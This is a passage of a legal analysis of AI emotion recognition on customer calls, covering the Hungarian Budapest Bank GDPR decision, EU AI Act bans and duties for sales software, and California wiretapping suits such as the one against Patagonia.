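### Notice and the right to object

The privacy notice contained no substantive information about voice analysis. The bank admitted this and, according to Lewis Silkin, said that an explanation would have made the introduction to each call too long.

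This is a weak excuse. "Software will estimate from your voice whether you are dissatisfied. Press 2 if you don't want this" takes less than ten seconds to say, and the bank could have put the details on its website. Necz's article on data processing with AI, *A mesterséges intelligencia felhasználásával történő adatkezelések egyes sajátos szempontjai* (2022), cites the case as an example of checking callers' emotional state in a way they can't see, which the GDPR's transparency principle rules out.

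The missing notice also made the right to object useless. When a company relies on legitimate interest, a person can object for reasons specific to her situation, and the company must stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. If the purpose is direct marketing, she needs no reason and the company must always stop. The authority found breaches of both rules. It treated the call-backs as marketing because their aim was to keep customers, a reading that Lewis Silkin considers broad but probably correct.

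If other authorities agree, the decision would greatly affect sales software, because a mood score that helps someone sell is much closer to marketing than a call back about a complaint. A customer could then refuse the analysis without giving a reason, and the company couldn't override the refusal by arguing that its commercial interest was more important.

### The impact assessment and protection by design

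A company must assess the risks in writing before it starts processing data in a way that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. Budapest Bank concluded in its own assessment that the analysis was high-risk, but the assessment contained no measures that would have reduced the risk. It mentioned information for customers and a right to object, neither of which existed. A company that finds a high risk it can't reduce is supposed to consult the data protection authority before it starts processing.

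The GDPR also requires companies to build data protection into their systems and to make the more protective setting the default. According to the authority's summary, the bank's system had no technical means of handling an objection, and the bank knew this when it planned and ran the analysis. A setting to exclude a call from the nightly scan would have solved this particular problem.

Lewis Silkin says the authority also found that the bank had used automated decision-making, which the firm calls "perhaps a questionable conclusion". The GDPR restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects, but that rule isn't among the 11 provisions in the authority's summary. The rule would have been hard to apply because employees chose whom to call.

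The rule may matter more for other products. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A mood score that determines who gets more time to pay an energy bill could therefore count as an automated decision, even if an employee approves each result. A chatbot's 25 per cent discount on a car rental probably isn't significant enough for the rule to apply.

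### The fine, the order and the court

The authority ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions, but let it continue the rest of the processing only if that processing complied with the GDPR. This suggests that a company can lawfully search calls for keywords if it handles the data properly.

The fine is still the highest Hungary has imposed under the GDPR, according to CMS's *GDPR Enforcement in Hungary* (2026). It was about two and a half times the total fines the authority imposed in 2025. It was modest by GDPR standards, since the law allows fines of up to €20 million for such breaches, or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover if that is higher. The order to stop probably matters more to most banks than the fine.

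Liber and Bereczki (2025) report in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* that a court later upheld the decision. They don't name the court or give its reasons, so their account doesn't show whether the judges agreed with the broader parts of the decision, such as treating call-backs as marketing. The decision doesn't bind authorities in other countries, although they apply the same law.

### When legitimate interest could be enough

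According to CMS, the authority didn't find AI analysis of calls unlawful in itself, but hinted that only informed consent, freely and actively given, could justify similar processing. A company that estimates customers' emotions in Hungary without their consent is therefore taking a considerable risk.

Legitimate interest is easiest to justify for a narrow tool that doesn't infer emotions. Suppose a phone company searches transcripts for "cancel my contract" and rings those customers the next day. It tells callers about this at the start of the call, lets them refuse and deletes the results after calling back. Customers who say they want to cancel would hardly be surprised to hear from the company, and the search reveals only what they chose to say.

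Emotion analysis is harder to defend than advertising because customers don't expect it. A company can sometimes rely on legitimate interest to advertise to an existing customer, for example by offering her products similar to ones she bought. In his thesis on AI and the law, Necz argues that even an existing customer wouldn't normally expect AI to analyse her behaviour, so a company would need another legal basis for the analysis.

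A company that still wanted to infer emotions from customers' calls would at least have to fix what Budapest Bank got wrong. It would need a separate balancing test for each purpose and evidence that the software works on its own callers, including those with strong accents or older voices. It would also have to show that a survey or a keyword search wouldn't be enough.

The deadline for objecting depends on when the software analyses the conversation. CMS notes that people must be able to object beforehand, since the right is useless once the analysis is over. Budapest Bank analysed its calls at night, so a caller could have objected as late as the end of the call. Live software starts with the customer's first words, so the company would have to offer the choice before the conversation begins or keep the software switched off until the customer has answered.

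The sales staff on the recording need a separate balancing test. The bank analysed employees' voices to measure their performance, and the authority said their subordinate position made them vulnerable, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*. Asking for their consent wouldn't solve the problem, because employees may agree only for fear of the consequences of refusing. The EU's AI Act now bans most workplace emotion recognition that uses faces or voices.

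### Consent on a sales call

Consent is valid only if it is free, specific, informed and unambiguous. Each condition causes its own difficulty on a sales call.

Consent is free only if the customer can refuse without losing anything. A company can't normally make emotion analysis a condition of buying a phone contract, because it doesn't need the analysis to provide one. It could offer a small reward for agreeing, but the larger the reward, the more missing out on it looks like a penalty for refusing. Consent is also doubtful when the customer depends on the company, like the tenant who needs more time to pay her energy supplier.

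Specific consent covers a particular use. Agreeing to be recorded doesn't cover emotion analysis, and agreeing to emotion analysis during the call doesn't cover keeping the scores or training the vendor's software. Necz gives the example of a supermarket that treats an online order as consent to analyse the shopper's behaviour for marketing, which would be unlawful. But a company doesn't have to describe every detail. Necz reports that a higher court in Frankfurt accepted consent to marketing from several companies because the wording named gas and electricity, so people knew what kind of offers to expect.

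Informed consent requires the company to tell the customer certain things first. In the EDPB's guidelines, as Necz summarises them, these are:

- who is using the data, and for what purpose;
- what type of data it is;
- that she can withdraw her consent;
- whether the company will use the data for automated decisions or profiling;
- what safeguards apply if the data leaves the EU.

This is too much to read aloud on every call, but the company could give the main points at the start and send the rest by text message or with the meeting invitation.

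Unambiguous consent requires an action, such as saying yes or pressing a key, so staying on the line isn't enough. The table applies these conditions to four invented announcements.

| What the customer hears | Is it valid consent to emotion analysis? |
|---|---|
| "We record calls for quality purposes." | No. It doesn't mention emotions, and she hasn't done anything to agree. |
| "Software will estimate your mood. By staying on the line, you agree." | No. She hasn't actively agreed, and she can refuse only by hanging up. |
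| "Press 1 to accept mood analysis. Otherwise we can't take your order." | No. The company has tied its service to something it doesn't need. |
| "Press 1 if software may estimate your mood to help our seller. Press 2 to continue without it." | Probably, if she has received the other information and 2 really switches the software off. |

The opt-in that Uniphore described in 2022 could be valid if a buyer who declined could still attend the meeting. Uniphore's current arrangement, which leaves it to buyers to object to the recording bot, doesn't produce valid consent, because silence doesn't count as agreement and a buyer who has to leave the meeting is penalized for refusing.

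The company must also be able to prove that the customer consented, and must let her withdraw consent as easily as she gave it. If she pressed 1 at the start and changes her mind when the price comes up, she should be able to press another key or tell the seller, who then needs a way to turn the software off during the call. If one of several buyers in a meeting refuses, the company has to leave that person's face and voice out of the analysis or not run it at all.

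### When a voice or a mood becomes specially protected data

The GDPR gives extra protection to certain data, including data about health, ethnic origin, political opinions, religion and sexual orientation, and to biometric data that a company uses to identify someone uniquely. A company can't use any of this data on the basis of legitimate interest. It needs one of a short list of exceptions, and explicit consent is the only realistic one for a sales call. Necz explains that a customer can give this consent by speaking, as long as she confirms it, for instance by pressing a button.

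According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Hungarian authority treated the bank's voice data as ordinary personal data, though high-risk because of the AI. The GDPR's wording supports this, because it gives biometric data special protection only when the data is used to uniquely identify someone. The bank's software used voices to estimate feelings and identified callers by the number attached to the call. If a bank used the same recording to check a caller's identity by her voice, it would be using specially protected data. The AI Act's definition of biometric data doesn't require unique identification, so voice data can be biometric under that law but not under the GDPR.

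A practical argument also supports the authority's approach. Call-centre staff have long written notes such as "customer upset about late card". If every record of a mood were health data, the company would need explicit consent to keep such a note, which would make it harder to help the customer and do little to protect her.

The opposing argument is that a voice can reveal much more than annoyance. Flat, slow speech may be a sign of depression or Parkinson's disease, and an accent may suggest where someone's family comes from. If software labels a caller "anxious" on every call for a year, the result is close to a health record, even if the company calls it something else.

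Rulings by the Court of Justice since the Budapest Bank decision have strengthened this argument. In August 2022 the court held that data can be specially protected if it reveals sensitive information indirectly, as when a spouse's name reveals someone's sexual orientation. In July 2023, in a case about Meta, it said that the protection applies whether or not the information revealed is correct. A vendor therefore can't avoid the rule by admitting that its software is often wrong.

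None of these cases was about emotions, and the court hasn't decided whether a mood is health data. Brief anger about a bill almost certainly isn't, while "depressed" almost certainly is if the label refers to the illness and not just sadness. Labels such as "anxious", "distressed" or "confused" fall in between, and they become more sensitive when a company stores them over many calls or uses them to look for vulnerable customers. A company can avoid the problem by leaving these labels out, but the transcript may still contain health data, for example if a customer explains that she missed a payment while in hospital.

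### Access, correction and retention

A customer can ask a company for a copy of her personal data, including opinions about her, and the company normally has a month to reply. In 2017 the Court of Justice ruled that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers were the candidate's personal data, and a program's guess that a caller was angry is hard to distinguish from those comments. A customer who suspects that a dealer has recorded her as "anxious, accepted first price" can therefore ask to see the record.

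A customer labelled anxious can also ask the company to correct the label. Neither side is likely to be able to prove how she felt, so a fair solution would be to delete the label or at least add her own account. If the company had no legal basis for the analysis, she can insist on deletion. In practice, people can use these rights only if they know about the analysis, which Budapest Bank's customers did not.

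The GDPR sets no fixed limit on how long a company may keep a mood score, but the company must not keep it in identifiable form for longer than its purpose requires. The authority did not list Budapest Bank's 45-day retention period among the breaches, so that period is a poor guide to what is allowed. A bank that calls customers back within a week doesn't obviously need to keep their scores for five more weeks.

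Liber and Bereczki describe another Hungarian case, which applied these limits to testing. The authority fined Digi, a telecoms company, €250,000 after a data breach. In October 2022, the Court of Justice explained that companies may use customers' data to run tests and fix errors only if this is compatible with the purpose for which they collected it, and may not keep it longer than necessary. The authority later reduced the fine to about €208,000. The same two conditions would apply to a vendor that keeps old sales calls in case they are useful for improving its software.

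A company can often delete the mood score and keep only the reason for it, such as a late delivery, which the customer can easily check. In guidance cited by Necz (2022), the Spanish data protection authority similarly recommends leaving out inferences about people that the purpose doesn't require.

### What other authorities have said

In a 2021 joint opinion on the draft AI Act, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, went further than the GDPR. They called using AI to infer emotions "highly undesirable" and said the law should prohibit it, except for certain health or research uses. The Hungarian authority cited this opinion in its Budapest Bank decision. Despite the advice, lawmakers didn't ban companies from inferring customers' emotions, so an authority that wants to stop a company from doing so still has to show a breach of the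 GDPR.

In Britain, which kept the GDPR's main rules after leaving the EU, the Information Commissioner's Office warned organisations in October 2022 to assess the risks before using emotion analysis. Its deputy commissioner, Stephen Bonner, said the office had not yet seen any such technology that satisfied data protection requirements. The warning was not a ruling on a particular product, but it gave British companies that bought one afterwards reason to expect that they might be investigated.

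In July 2025, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, called emotion recognition dubious and risky in a report that covered customer service, smartwatches and language models. Its advice on the AI Act's ban is about workers and students, so it doesn't settle what a company may do with a customer's voice.

These statements are much less detailed than the Hungarian decision, and none describes exactly what a lawful system would look like. CMS reports that the Hungarian authority has since reviewed how banks use AI, including where their training data comes from and how they check their models' accuracy, and that it has signalled more large sector-wide reviews for 2026.

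## The EU AI Act applied to a sales call

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, treats sellers and customers very differently, whereas data protection law gives everyone on a recorded call broadly the same rights. Suppose a man in Munich who sells fitted kitchens is on a recorded video call with a customer in Vienna. His employer has bought software that analyses both people's faces and voices. When he names the price, the software labels the customer "doubtful, 0.7" and the seller "nervous, 0.6".

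The Act bans the employer from producing the second label. It allows the first if the company tells her about the software, and it will add stricter duties in December 2027. Much of the detail comes from non-binding guidelines by the European Commission, the EU's executive body. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### Why the ban protects only the seller

Since 2 February 2025, companies may not use AI to infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), a call centre may not use webcams and voice recognition to track its employees' anger, but it may track its customers' anger or impatience, for example to help staff cope.

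"Workplace" includes virtual spaces, and the ban covers contractors, trainees, volunteers and job applicants as well as employees, so the kitchen company couldn't avoid it by hiring a freelance seller. The exceptions are narrow. "Safety" means protecting life and health, not preventing theft or fraud, and an employer can't justify the software by saying it monitors for stress or burnout.

The Commission's original 2021 proposal didn't include the ban, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, which welcomes the ban. Lawmakers gave two main reasons for it. One is that the science is weak, because the way people express emotions varies across cultures and situations, and even within one person. The other is that employers have more power than employees. An employee can't easily refuse the software, and he could lose a promotion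 if it mislabels his emotions.

The first reason applies equally to the customer, since software that misreads his face can misread hers. Only the second explains why the Act treats her differently, and it fits this example because she can hang up and buy a kitchen elsewhere. Customers who depend on the company, such as the tenant who needs more time to pay her energy bill, can't leave so easily, but the ban doesn't protect them either.

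### The exception for training

The Commission's guidelines allow a call centre to analyse employees' emotions for personal training. The results must not reach anyone responsible for personnel decisions or affect the employee's assessment, promotion or working relationship. The kitchen seller could therefore practise with the software and privately review the moments it labelled "nervous".

This would be hard to arrange in many sales teams, where the manager who coaches a seller also decides the seller's bonus. A dashboard that shows the manager every seller's scores would probably break the condition, even if the company called it a coaching tool. Uniphore's "Seller EQ" score includes the seller's own sentiment, so it would carry this risk in the EU if the software inferred that sentiment from the seller's face or voice.

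The exception is also legally uncertain. The Act itself mentions only medical and safety reasons, so a court could decide that the Commission's exception is too broad.

### One tool that hears both people

The safest design records the seller and the customer on separate channels and runs emotion analysis only on the customer's channel. This is easy on most video calls but harder in a showroom, where one microphone may pick up the seller, a colleague and the customer.

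The guidelines discuss a similar case, in which cameras that look for aggressive behaviour at a football stadium also film the security staff. The company must take precautions against analysing the staff. If it can't completely avoid analysing them, the system still falls outside the ban because its main aim isn't to assess employees' emotions. The company must still make sure that employees don't suffer as a result. The same reasoning could probably cover a showroom microphone system that occasionally analyses the seller's voice by mistake instead of the customer's, but not the software in the example, which scores the seller on purpose.

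The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the ban's effect is unclear when emotion inference is only a secondary function, as in software that mainly transcribes meetings. A company that buys such software would be wise to switch off emotion inference for its own staff. It should also do so for internal meetings because, according to the guidelines, the ban covers monitoring the emotional tone of a team's video calls.

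A company might instead use the customers' scores to judge the seller, concluding that he is bad at his job if his customers keep sounding frustrated. The ban doesn't obviously apply, because the software has inferred only the customers' emotions. But the Act separately lists AI that evaluates workers' performance as high-risk, so the company would face the stricter duties for that use too.

The customer may be at work as well. Suppose she is buying 40 kitchens for a housing company and takes the call at her desk. The ban covers inferring the emotions of "a natural person" in the workplace and doesn't say that the employer must be the one doing it, so read literally, it could protect her. The Commission's statement that systems for addressing customers fall outside the ban suggests that it doesn't, as does the reason for the ban, because the kitchen company isn't her employer. However, none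 of the Commission's examples deals with a business buyer. The argument for applying the ban would be much stronger if the kitchen company gave her emotion scores to her employer.

### What counts as emotion recognition

Under the Act, software is an emotion recognition system if its purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. The Act defines biometric data as personal data produced by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Unlike under the GDPR, the data doesn't have to identify anyone uniquely.

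The workplace ban doesn't use the term "emotion recognition system", but the Commission interprets the ban as limited to systems that meet the term's definition. The definition therefore matters for both the salesperson and the customer.

| What the software does | Is it emotion recognition? |
|---|---|
| Counts smiles | No, if it only counts them |
| Turns smiles and gaze into an "interest" score | Very probably |
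| Estimates from the voice how likely someone is to buy | Probably, but unsettled |
| Rates the mood of a typed chat from its words | No |
| Infers mood from how someone types | Yes |
| Rates the mood of a call from its transcript | Probably not, but unsettled |

The Act's definition of emotion recognition excludes the mere detection of obvious expressions and gestures. In the Commission's example, a broadcaster may count how often its newsreaders smile at the camera. Concluding that someone is happy is emotion recognition, as is concluding from a missing smile that an employee is unhappy with customers. The kitchen company could therefore count the seller's smiles but not turn the count into a mood score.

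The exclusion ends when smiles are "used for" inferring emotions, but the Act doesn't say whether this includes inferences made by a person. For example, a program might report "14 smiles" to a manager, who then decides that the seller was cheerful. Sybill, which said it detected behaviour such as nodding rather than emotions, could reasonably argue that the Act doesn't cover it, provided that its software doesn't infer enthusiasm from the nods.

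According to the guidelines, finding that someone shows an "angry attitude" counts as emotion recognition, and schools may not use emotion recognition to infer students' interest and attention. A score for a buyer's interest based on her face would therefore very probably count too, even if the vendor calls it "engagement". Fatigue and pain don't count, because they are physical states.

**"Likely to buy".** The word "intentions" in the definition matters most for sales. Software that infers from a customer's voice that she intends to buy meets the definition, even if it names no emotion. But a vendor could argue that its score predicts the sale, not her intention. A model trained on sales records, as in Cogito's experiment with an American insurer, could predict sales without labelling an intention.

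The argument is weak for a live call, since a seller would read "82 per cent likely to buy" as a statement about what the customer wants. The *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) also interpret "emotions or intentions" broadly, but they don't give a purchase score as an example. NICE's "Likelihood to Buy" is easier to classify because it is based only on the words spoken.

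Software that infers emotions only from the content of typed text falls outside the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system. If a customer types "Okay, that's fine" into a chat window, the company can have a language model rate her mood without any duty under the emotion recognition rules. If the software also measures how long she pauses between keystrokes, the rules apply, because the Commission treats typing patterns as biometric data.

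The Commission's examples of text are things people wrote, but on the kitchen call, software has to process the customer's voice to produce the transcript. The best reading is probably that a plain transcript isn't biometric data, because it records what she said but not how her voice sounded. On that reading, a tool that infers her mood only from the transcript would be outside the rules.

There are two arguments against this. The Commission's draft treats several AI components with a combined purpose as one system, so an authority might assess the speech recognition and the mood analysis together. Transcripts can also contain more than words. Hume AI's voice agent adds labels such as "slightly disappointed" based on the sound of the voice, and a model that relies on those labels is clearly using biometric data. Zoom's engagement score, which uses response times and changes of speaker, is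 harder to classify because these are patterns of behaviour, but much cruder than the typing rhythms and ways of walking that the Commission lists.

### Telling the customer

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(3) has required the deployer to tell people that an emotion recognition system is operating on them. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, here the kitchen company, not the vendor or the individual seller. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) allow a written, spoken or symbolic notice if it is clear, separate from other information and accessible to people with disabilities.

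The notice must come no later than the customer's first exposure to the system. On the kitchen call, the company could show or read out "Software will estimate your emotions from your face and voice during this call" before the analysis starts. A message that mentions only recording and note-taking, like Sybill's in 2022, wouldn't be enough.

The duty also covers software that analyses a recording later, as Budapest Bank's did each night. A company that buys emotion software after recording calls would presumably have to contact those customers before running it on the old recordings. Analysing only new calls may be simpler.

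Article 50(3) doesn't give the customer a right to refuse the analysis or require the company to explain why it is analysing her. The company could tell her that software is estimating her emotions without mentioning that it will use the estimate to decide whether to give her a discount. *Sistemi UI za biometrično kategorizacijo in prepoznavanje čustev*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, notes that data protection law may still require the company to give its reason. The company also needs a legal basis under that law, because telling her about the analysis doesn't make it lawful.

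If the customer talks to an AI voice agent instead of a human seller, the provider must design the agent so that she knows from the start that she is talking to AI, unless this is obvious. The company using the agent must also tell her at the start if it is inferring emotions from her voice.

It is less clear whether the Act applies when the seller is outside the EU. It covers a foreign deployer if the system's output is "used in the Union". If a voice agent run from Texas changes its replies to a customer in Vienna based on her inferred mood, that condition is probably met, because she hears the result in the EU. If a human seller in Texas reads her mood score, he uses the output in Texas, though it affects someone in Vienna. The Commission's examples, which are about published media and advertisements, don't settle this.

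A company that gives no notice risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. The higher figure is the limit for large companies and the lower one for small and medium-sized ones, according to McCann FitzGerald's *AI Transparency* (2026). A group with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million, and a kitchen company with a turnover of €20 million up to €600,000. The limits rise to €35 million or 7 per cent for breaking a ban, such as the one on scoring the seller. National market surveillance authorities, which supervise products on sale, do most of the enforcement, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

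### High-risk status and the delay

The Act classifies emotion recognition as high-risk where it doesn't ban it, so both the provider that builds the system and the deployer that uses it must meet extra requirements.

The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 give an example close to the kitchen call. In it, a call centre's software evaluates the tone, pitch and volume of customers' voices to estimate satisfaction or decide when to transfer an angry caller to a human. The draft classifies this as high-risk even if the company only wants statistics or the software doesn't identify the caller. Leaving the final decision to a seller wouldn't change the classification.

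The Commission's draft guidelines aren't final. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) reports that the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July 2026 and promised a final version by the end of the year. It doesn't appear to have published one by early December. The examples in the draft may change, but the Act itself lists emotion recognition as high-risk, and guidelines can't remove it from that list.

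A provider can exempt a listed system from the high-risk category if it does only a minor job, such as a narrow procedural or preparatory task. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, which means automatically evaluating personal aspects such as their interests or behaviour. Software that labels a customer doubtful or likely to buy almost certainly profiles them. The Commission's draft guidelines from 2026 leave room for the exemption in principle, while its final guidelines on transparency from the same year describe every permitted emotion recognition system as high-risk. This difference is unlikely to help many sales products.

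These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The EU published it nine days before the original date. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and that only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had come out.

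The missing standards matter more for emotion recognition than for most high-risk software. Under the Act, providers of most other high-risk systems can check their own compliance, but a provider of emotion recognition can do so only if it follows harmonised standards. Otherwise, an independent body has to assess the system.

### What the high-risk duties would change

The Act requires a system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy for its purpose but sets no minimum score. The provider's instructions for the deployer must include the system's accuracy level, how the provider measured it, known limitations and, where appropriate, how well the system works for particular groups of people.

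This would improve on CallHippo's unexplained 92 per cent. But the Act doesn't specify whose labels count as correct, so a vendor could still report only how often its software agrees with outside observers. The kitchen company should ask how the vendor determined what the people in its test were feeling.

The appropriate level of accuracy is also uncertain. The best system in the 2025 Interspeech contest chose the same emotion as listeners on 43 per cent of clips. That might be acceptable for a monthly report on thousands of calls, but not for deciding which customers get a discount.

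**Data.** A provider must train and test its system on data that is relevant and sufficiently representative of the people and setting the system is for. Sales software trained mainly on actors or scenes from *Friends* would be hard to defend. The provider must also look for biases that could lead to discrimination, and take steps to prevent them. Wang found that some models labelled most older people's neutral faces sad or angry. A provider would have to look for this kind of error before selling its software to a company with many retired customers.

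The Act requires data to be free of errors only "to the best extent possible". It is unclear how much this requires of emotion labels, because the Act doesn't specify whether a label is an error when the observer followed the labelling instructions but the person felt something else. For example, an observer may correctly follow instructions to label a smile "happy" even though the person was frustrated.

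The provider must design the system so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the right training and authority. If the system showed the kitchen seller "doubtful, 0.7", he would probably also need to know what the number means and how often the label is wrong, and he should be free to ignore it without his manager marking him down.

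An AI agent that changes its offer in half a second is harder to oversee. The Act doesn't require a person to approve every sentence, so the company could set limits on what the agent may offer, review samples of calls and switch off the emotion labels if they cause problems. These checks would catch a pattern of bad offers, but often too late to help the individual customer.

The kitchen company would itself have to follow the vendor's instructions, monitor how the system performs and normally keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the system helped make decisions about customers, the company would have to tell them. A customer could demand an explanation of a decision that significantly affected her, such as a refusal to let her pay later. She probably couldn't demand one for missing out on a worktop discount.

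A company can also take on the vendor's duties by accident. Suppose the kitchen company uploads its recordings to a general AI assistant and asks how each customer felt about the price. If the assistant's provider didn't intend it for emotion recognition, the company has changed the assistant's purpose and may become the provider of a high-risk system. It would then have to test and document the system, which few kitchen companies could do.

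### When emotion-based selling becomes illegal

Two other bans, in force since February 2025, could apply to the customer's side of the call. One covers AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The other covers AI that exploits someone's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Each ban applies only if the AI distorts the person's behaviour, or is intended to, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

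Most emotion-based selling wouldn't meet these conditions. If the software detects doubt in someone buying a kitchen and the seller offers 10 per cent off, the customer pays less. The Act's introduction also states that ordinary lawful advertising isn't harmful manipulation in itself.

A loan could be different. Suppose the kitchen costs €12,000 and the customer starts to sound anxious when the seller mentions monthly payments. The software has learned that anxious customers accept longer loans, so it prompts the seller to offer a loan over ten years instead of three. At 1 per cent interest a month, her monthly payment falls from about €399 to €172, but the total interest rises from about €2,350 to €8,660.

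If she is already in debt and the system steers people like her into such loans, the ban on exploiting vulnerability could apply. An authority would have to show that the system exploited her economic situation, that this materially changed what she did and that the extra €6,310 or so was significant harm. The company couldn't defend itself just by saying it hadn't intended this, because the effect is enough. It would have a better defence if the seller had shown her both totals and she had preferred the lower payment.

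The list of vulnerabilities doesn't include fear or grief. A woman who buys too much insurance because she is frightened after a burglary isn't necessarily old, disabled or poor. An authority would have to rely on the other ban and show that timing the pitch to her fear was a manipulative technique that seriously impaired her ability to decide. The bans would usually not cover small losses either. If software detects relief and the seller therefore holds out for another £100, the customer's loss is probably too small to count as significant harm. Consumer law may still cover such cases.

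Unlike the emotion recognition rules, these two bans don't depend on biometric data. A chatbot that finds signs of financial desperation in typed messages and uses them to sell a ruinous loan could break the law.

### Are the customer rules too weak or too broad?

The EU's data protection authorities wanted a general ban on emotion recognition with a few exceptions, and digital rights groups including Access Now campaigned for a complete ban. Lawmakers accepted much of the argument that the science is weak, but banned the technology only at work and in education. If the software is too unreliable to judge the seller, these critics can fairly ask why the company may use it on the customer. Pereira and Rodrigues (2025), in *Emotion Recognition Technology and Fundamental Rights*, accept that the technology could personalise online content more precisely, but argue that it raises significant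 problems for fundamental rights, including data protection.

The delay adds to this complaint. Until December 2027, the Act gives the kitchen customer little beyond a notice and protection from extreme manipulation. Even after that, a system that was on the market before the deadline will have to meet the high-risk requirements only if its design changes significantly. Sales software changes often, so many products will probably lose this exemption, but vendors have a reason to sell before the deadline and describe later changes as minor.

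Another weakness is that the emotion rules exclude text. A company that wants to know whether a customer is anxious about money may learn more from "I can't go above 200 a month" than from her voice. A language model can use those words to time an offer without triggering the notice duty, while a cruder program that measures the pitch of her voice triggers all the emotion rules.

Companies complain that the high-risk rules cost too much for what they achieve. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked the EU for a two-year pause, though they objected to the complexity of the rules in general, not to those on emotion recognition. The Commission's draft gives companies some grounds to complain about the emotion recognition rules too. It classifies a smartwatch that shows its wearer her mood as high-risk, even if nobody else sees the result. It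 also puts a call centre that only wants satisfaction statistics in the same class as one that transfers angry callers, although a wrong label does much less harm in a monthly average. A small vendor might abandon a useful tool for finding distressed callers because it can't afford the testing.

The stronger criticism is that the Act bases its emotion rules on the wrong distinction, which is whether the data is biometric. The harm to the kitchen customer depends mainly on whether the company uses her mood to help her or to set her price, and the rules hardly distinguish between these uses. Limiting the rules to biometric data does have a practical benefit, because a company that switches to transcripts to avoid them will stop analysing faces and voices. But it could still use the customer's words to work out how much she is willing to pay, and Article 50(3) wouldn't require it to tell her.

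## American lawsuits over AI analysis of customer calls

In January 2024 Michelle Gills, a California resident, called the customer service line of Patagonia, the outdoor clothing company. On 11 July she sued the company in the California Superior Court on behalf of herself and other callers. Patagonia told callers that a call "may be recorded for quality training purposes", according to Fashion Dive. Gills alleges that it didn't tell them that Talkdesk, a call-centre software maker, was also recording and analysing what they said.

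Security Boulevard's *Patagonia Sued for Using AI-Based Software to Analyze Customer Calls* describes three Talkdesk products in the complaint. Experience Analytics transcribes conversations and estimates the customer's intent and sentiment. Quality Management uses tone and phrasing to measure the customer's emotional state. Copilot listens during the call and suggests replies to the agent. Talkdesk also keeps a history of each customer's conversations, so a company can follow a customer from phone calls to text messages. But the complaint doesn't make clear which of these products Patagonia used, so perhaps nobody measured Gills's emotions.

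Gills made four claims against Patagonia, the only defendant, as Fisher (2024) explains in *Talkdesk Customer Patagonia Sued Over Its Use of Contact Center AI*. Two are under the California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA) and one under the right to privacy in California's constitution. The fourth is for intrusion upon seclusion, a long-established civil wrong that covers highly offensive prying into someone's private affairs. Gills also alleges that Talkdesk used the calls to train its AI, and that Patagonia's online privacy notice did not mention Talkdesk or ask customers to agree to anything.

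Patagonia's announcement was typical of the industry. Max Ball, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Fashion Dive's sister publication that contact centres used to listen to 1 or 2 per cent of recordings to check the quality of agents' work. The phrase "quality training" describes that practice well, but few callers who heard it would guess that software was estimating their mood.

No court appears to have published a ruling on Gills's complaint, and it is unclear whether the case is still pending. Rulings in similar cases give some idea of how strong her claims are.

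### A tape recorder or an eavesdropper?

California passed CIPA in 1967, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Section 631 bans tapping a phone line, and bans reading or learning the contents of a message in transit without the consent of everyone involved. It also covers anyone who uses information obtained this way or helps someone else obtain it. Section 632 bans recording or eavesdropping on a confidential conversation without everyone's consent. A conversation is confidential if someone taking part reasonably expects that nobody is overhearing or recording it.

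A person can claim $5,000 per violation without proving that she lost money. If 10,000 callers each had one unlawful call, their claims would total $50 million, which is why lawyers bring these cases as class actions.

Section 631 doesn't apply to the people having the conversation, because they can't eavesdrop on themselves. Courts usually explain this exemption with two cases. In *Rogers v. Ulrich* (1975), a man did not violate section 631 by recording his own phone call and later playing the tape to other people. In *Ribas v. Clark* (1985), a woman had someone listen in secretly while she spoke to her former husband, and the California Supreme Court held that the former husband could sue the listener. The exemption doesn't extend to section 632, so a company that secretly records its own confidential calls can still violate that section.

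Talkdesk's software resembles the tape recorder because Patagonia chose it as a tool, but it also resembles the secret listener because another company runs it and may learn from the calls. Federal district courts disagree about how to classify such a vendor. Under the "extension" test, from *Graham v. Noom* (2021), the vendor is the company's tool unless it uses the data for its own purposes. Under the "capability" test, from *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2023), the vendor is a separate listener if it could use the data that way, even if it never has.

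The main argument for the capability test is the wording of section 631. A separate clause bans using intercepted information, so the ban on listening would be nearly redundant if every violation required use. The court in *Ribas* also didn't ask what the listener had planned to do with the information. An argument for the extension test is that nearly every company relies on outside suppliers for its phones, and it seems harsh to call a supplier an eavesdropper for something it could do but hasn't done.

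Suppose two vendors analyse the call in which a customer answers a price with "Okay, that's fine", and both tell the seller "doubtful, 0.7". One vendor's contract bars it from using the recording for anything else. The other has reserved the right to train its software on recordings but hasn't done so. Under the capability test, only the second vendor is an eavesdropper, although both made the same inference. The test protects customers from an outside company with its own interest in their calls, but much less from the seller.

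### Claims that California's federal courts allowed

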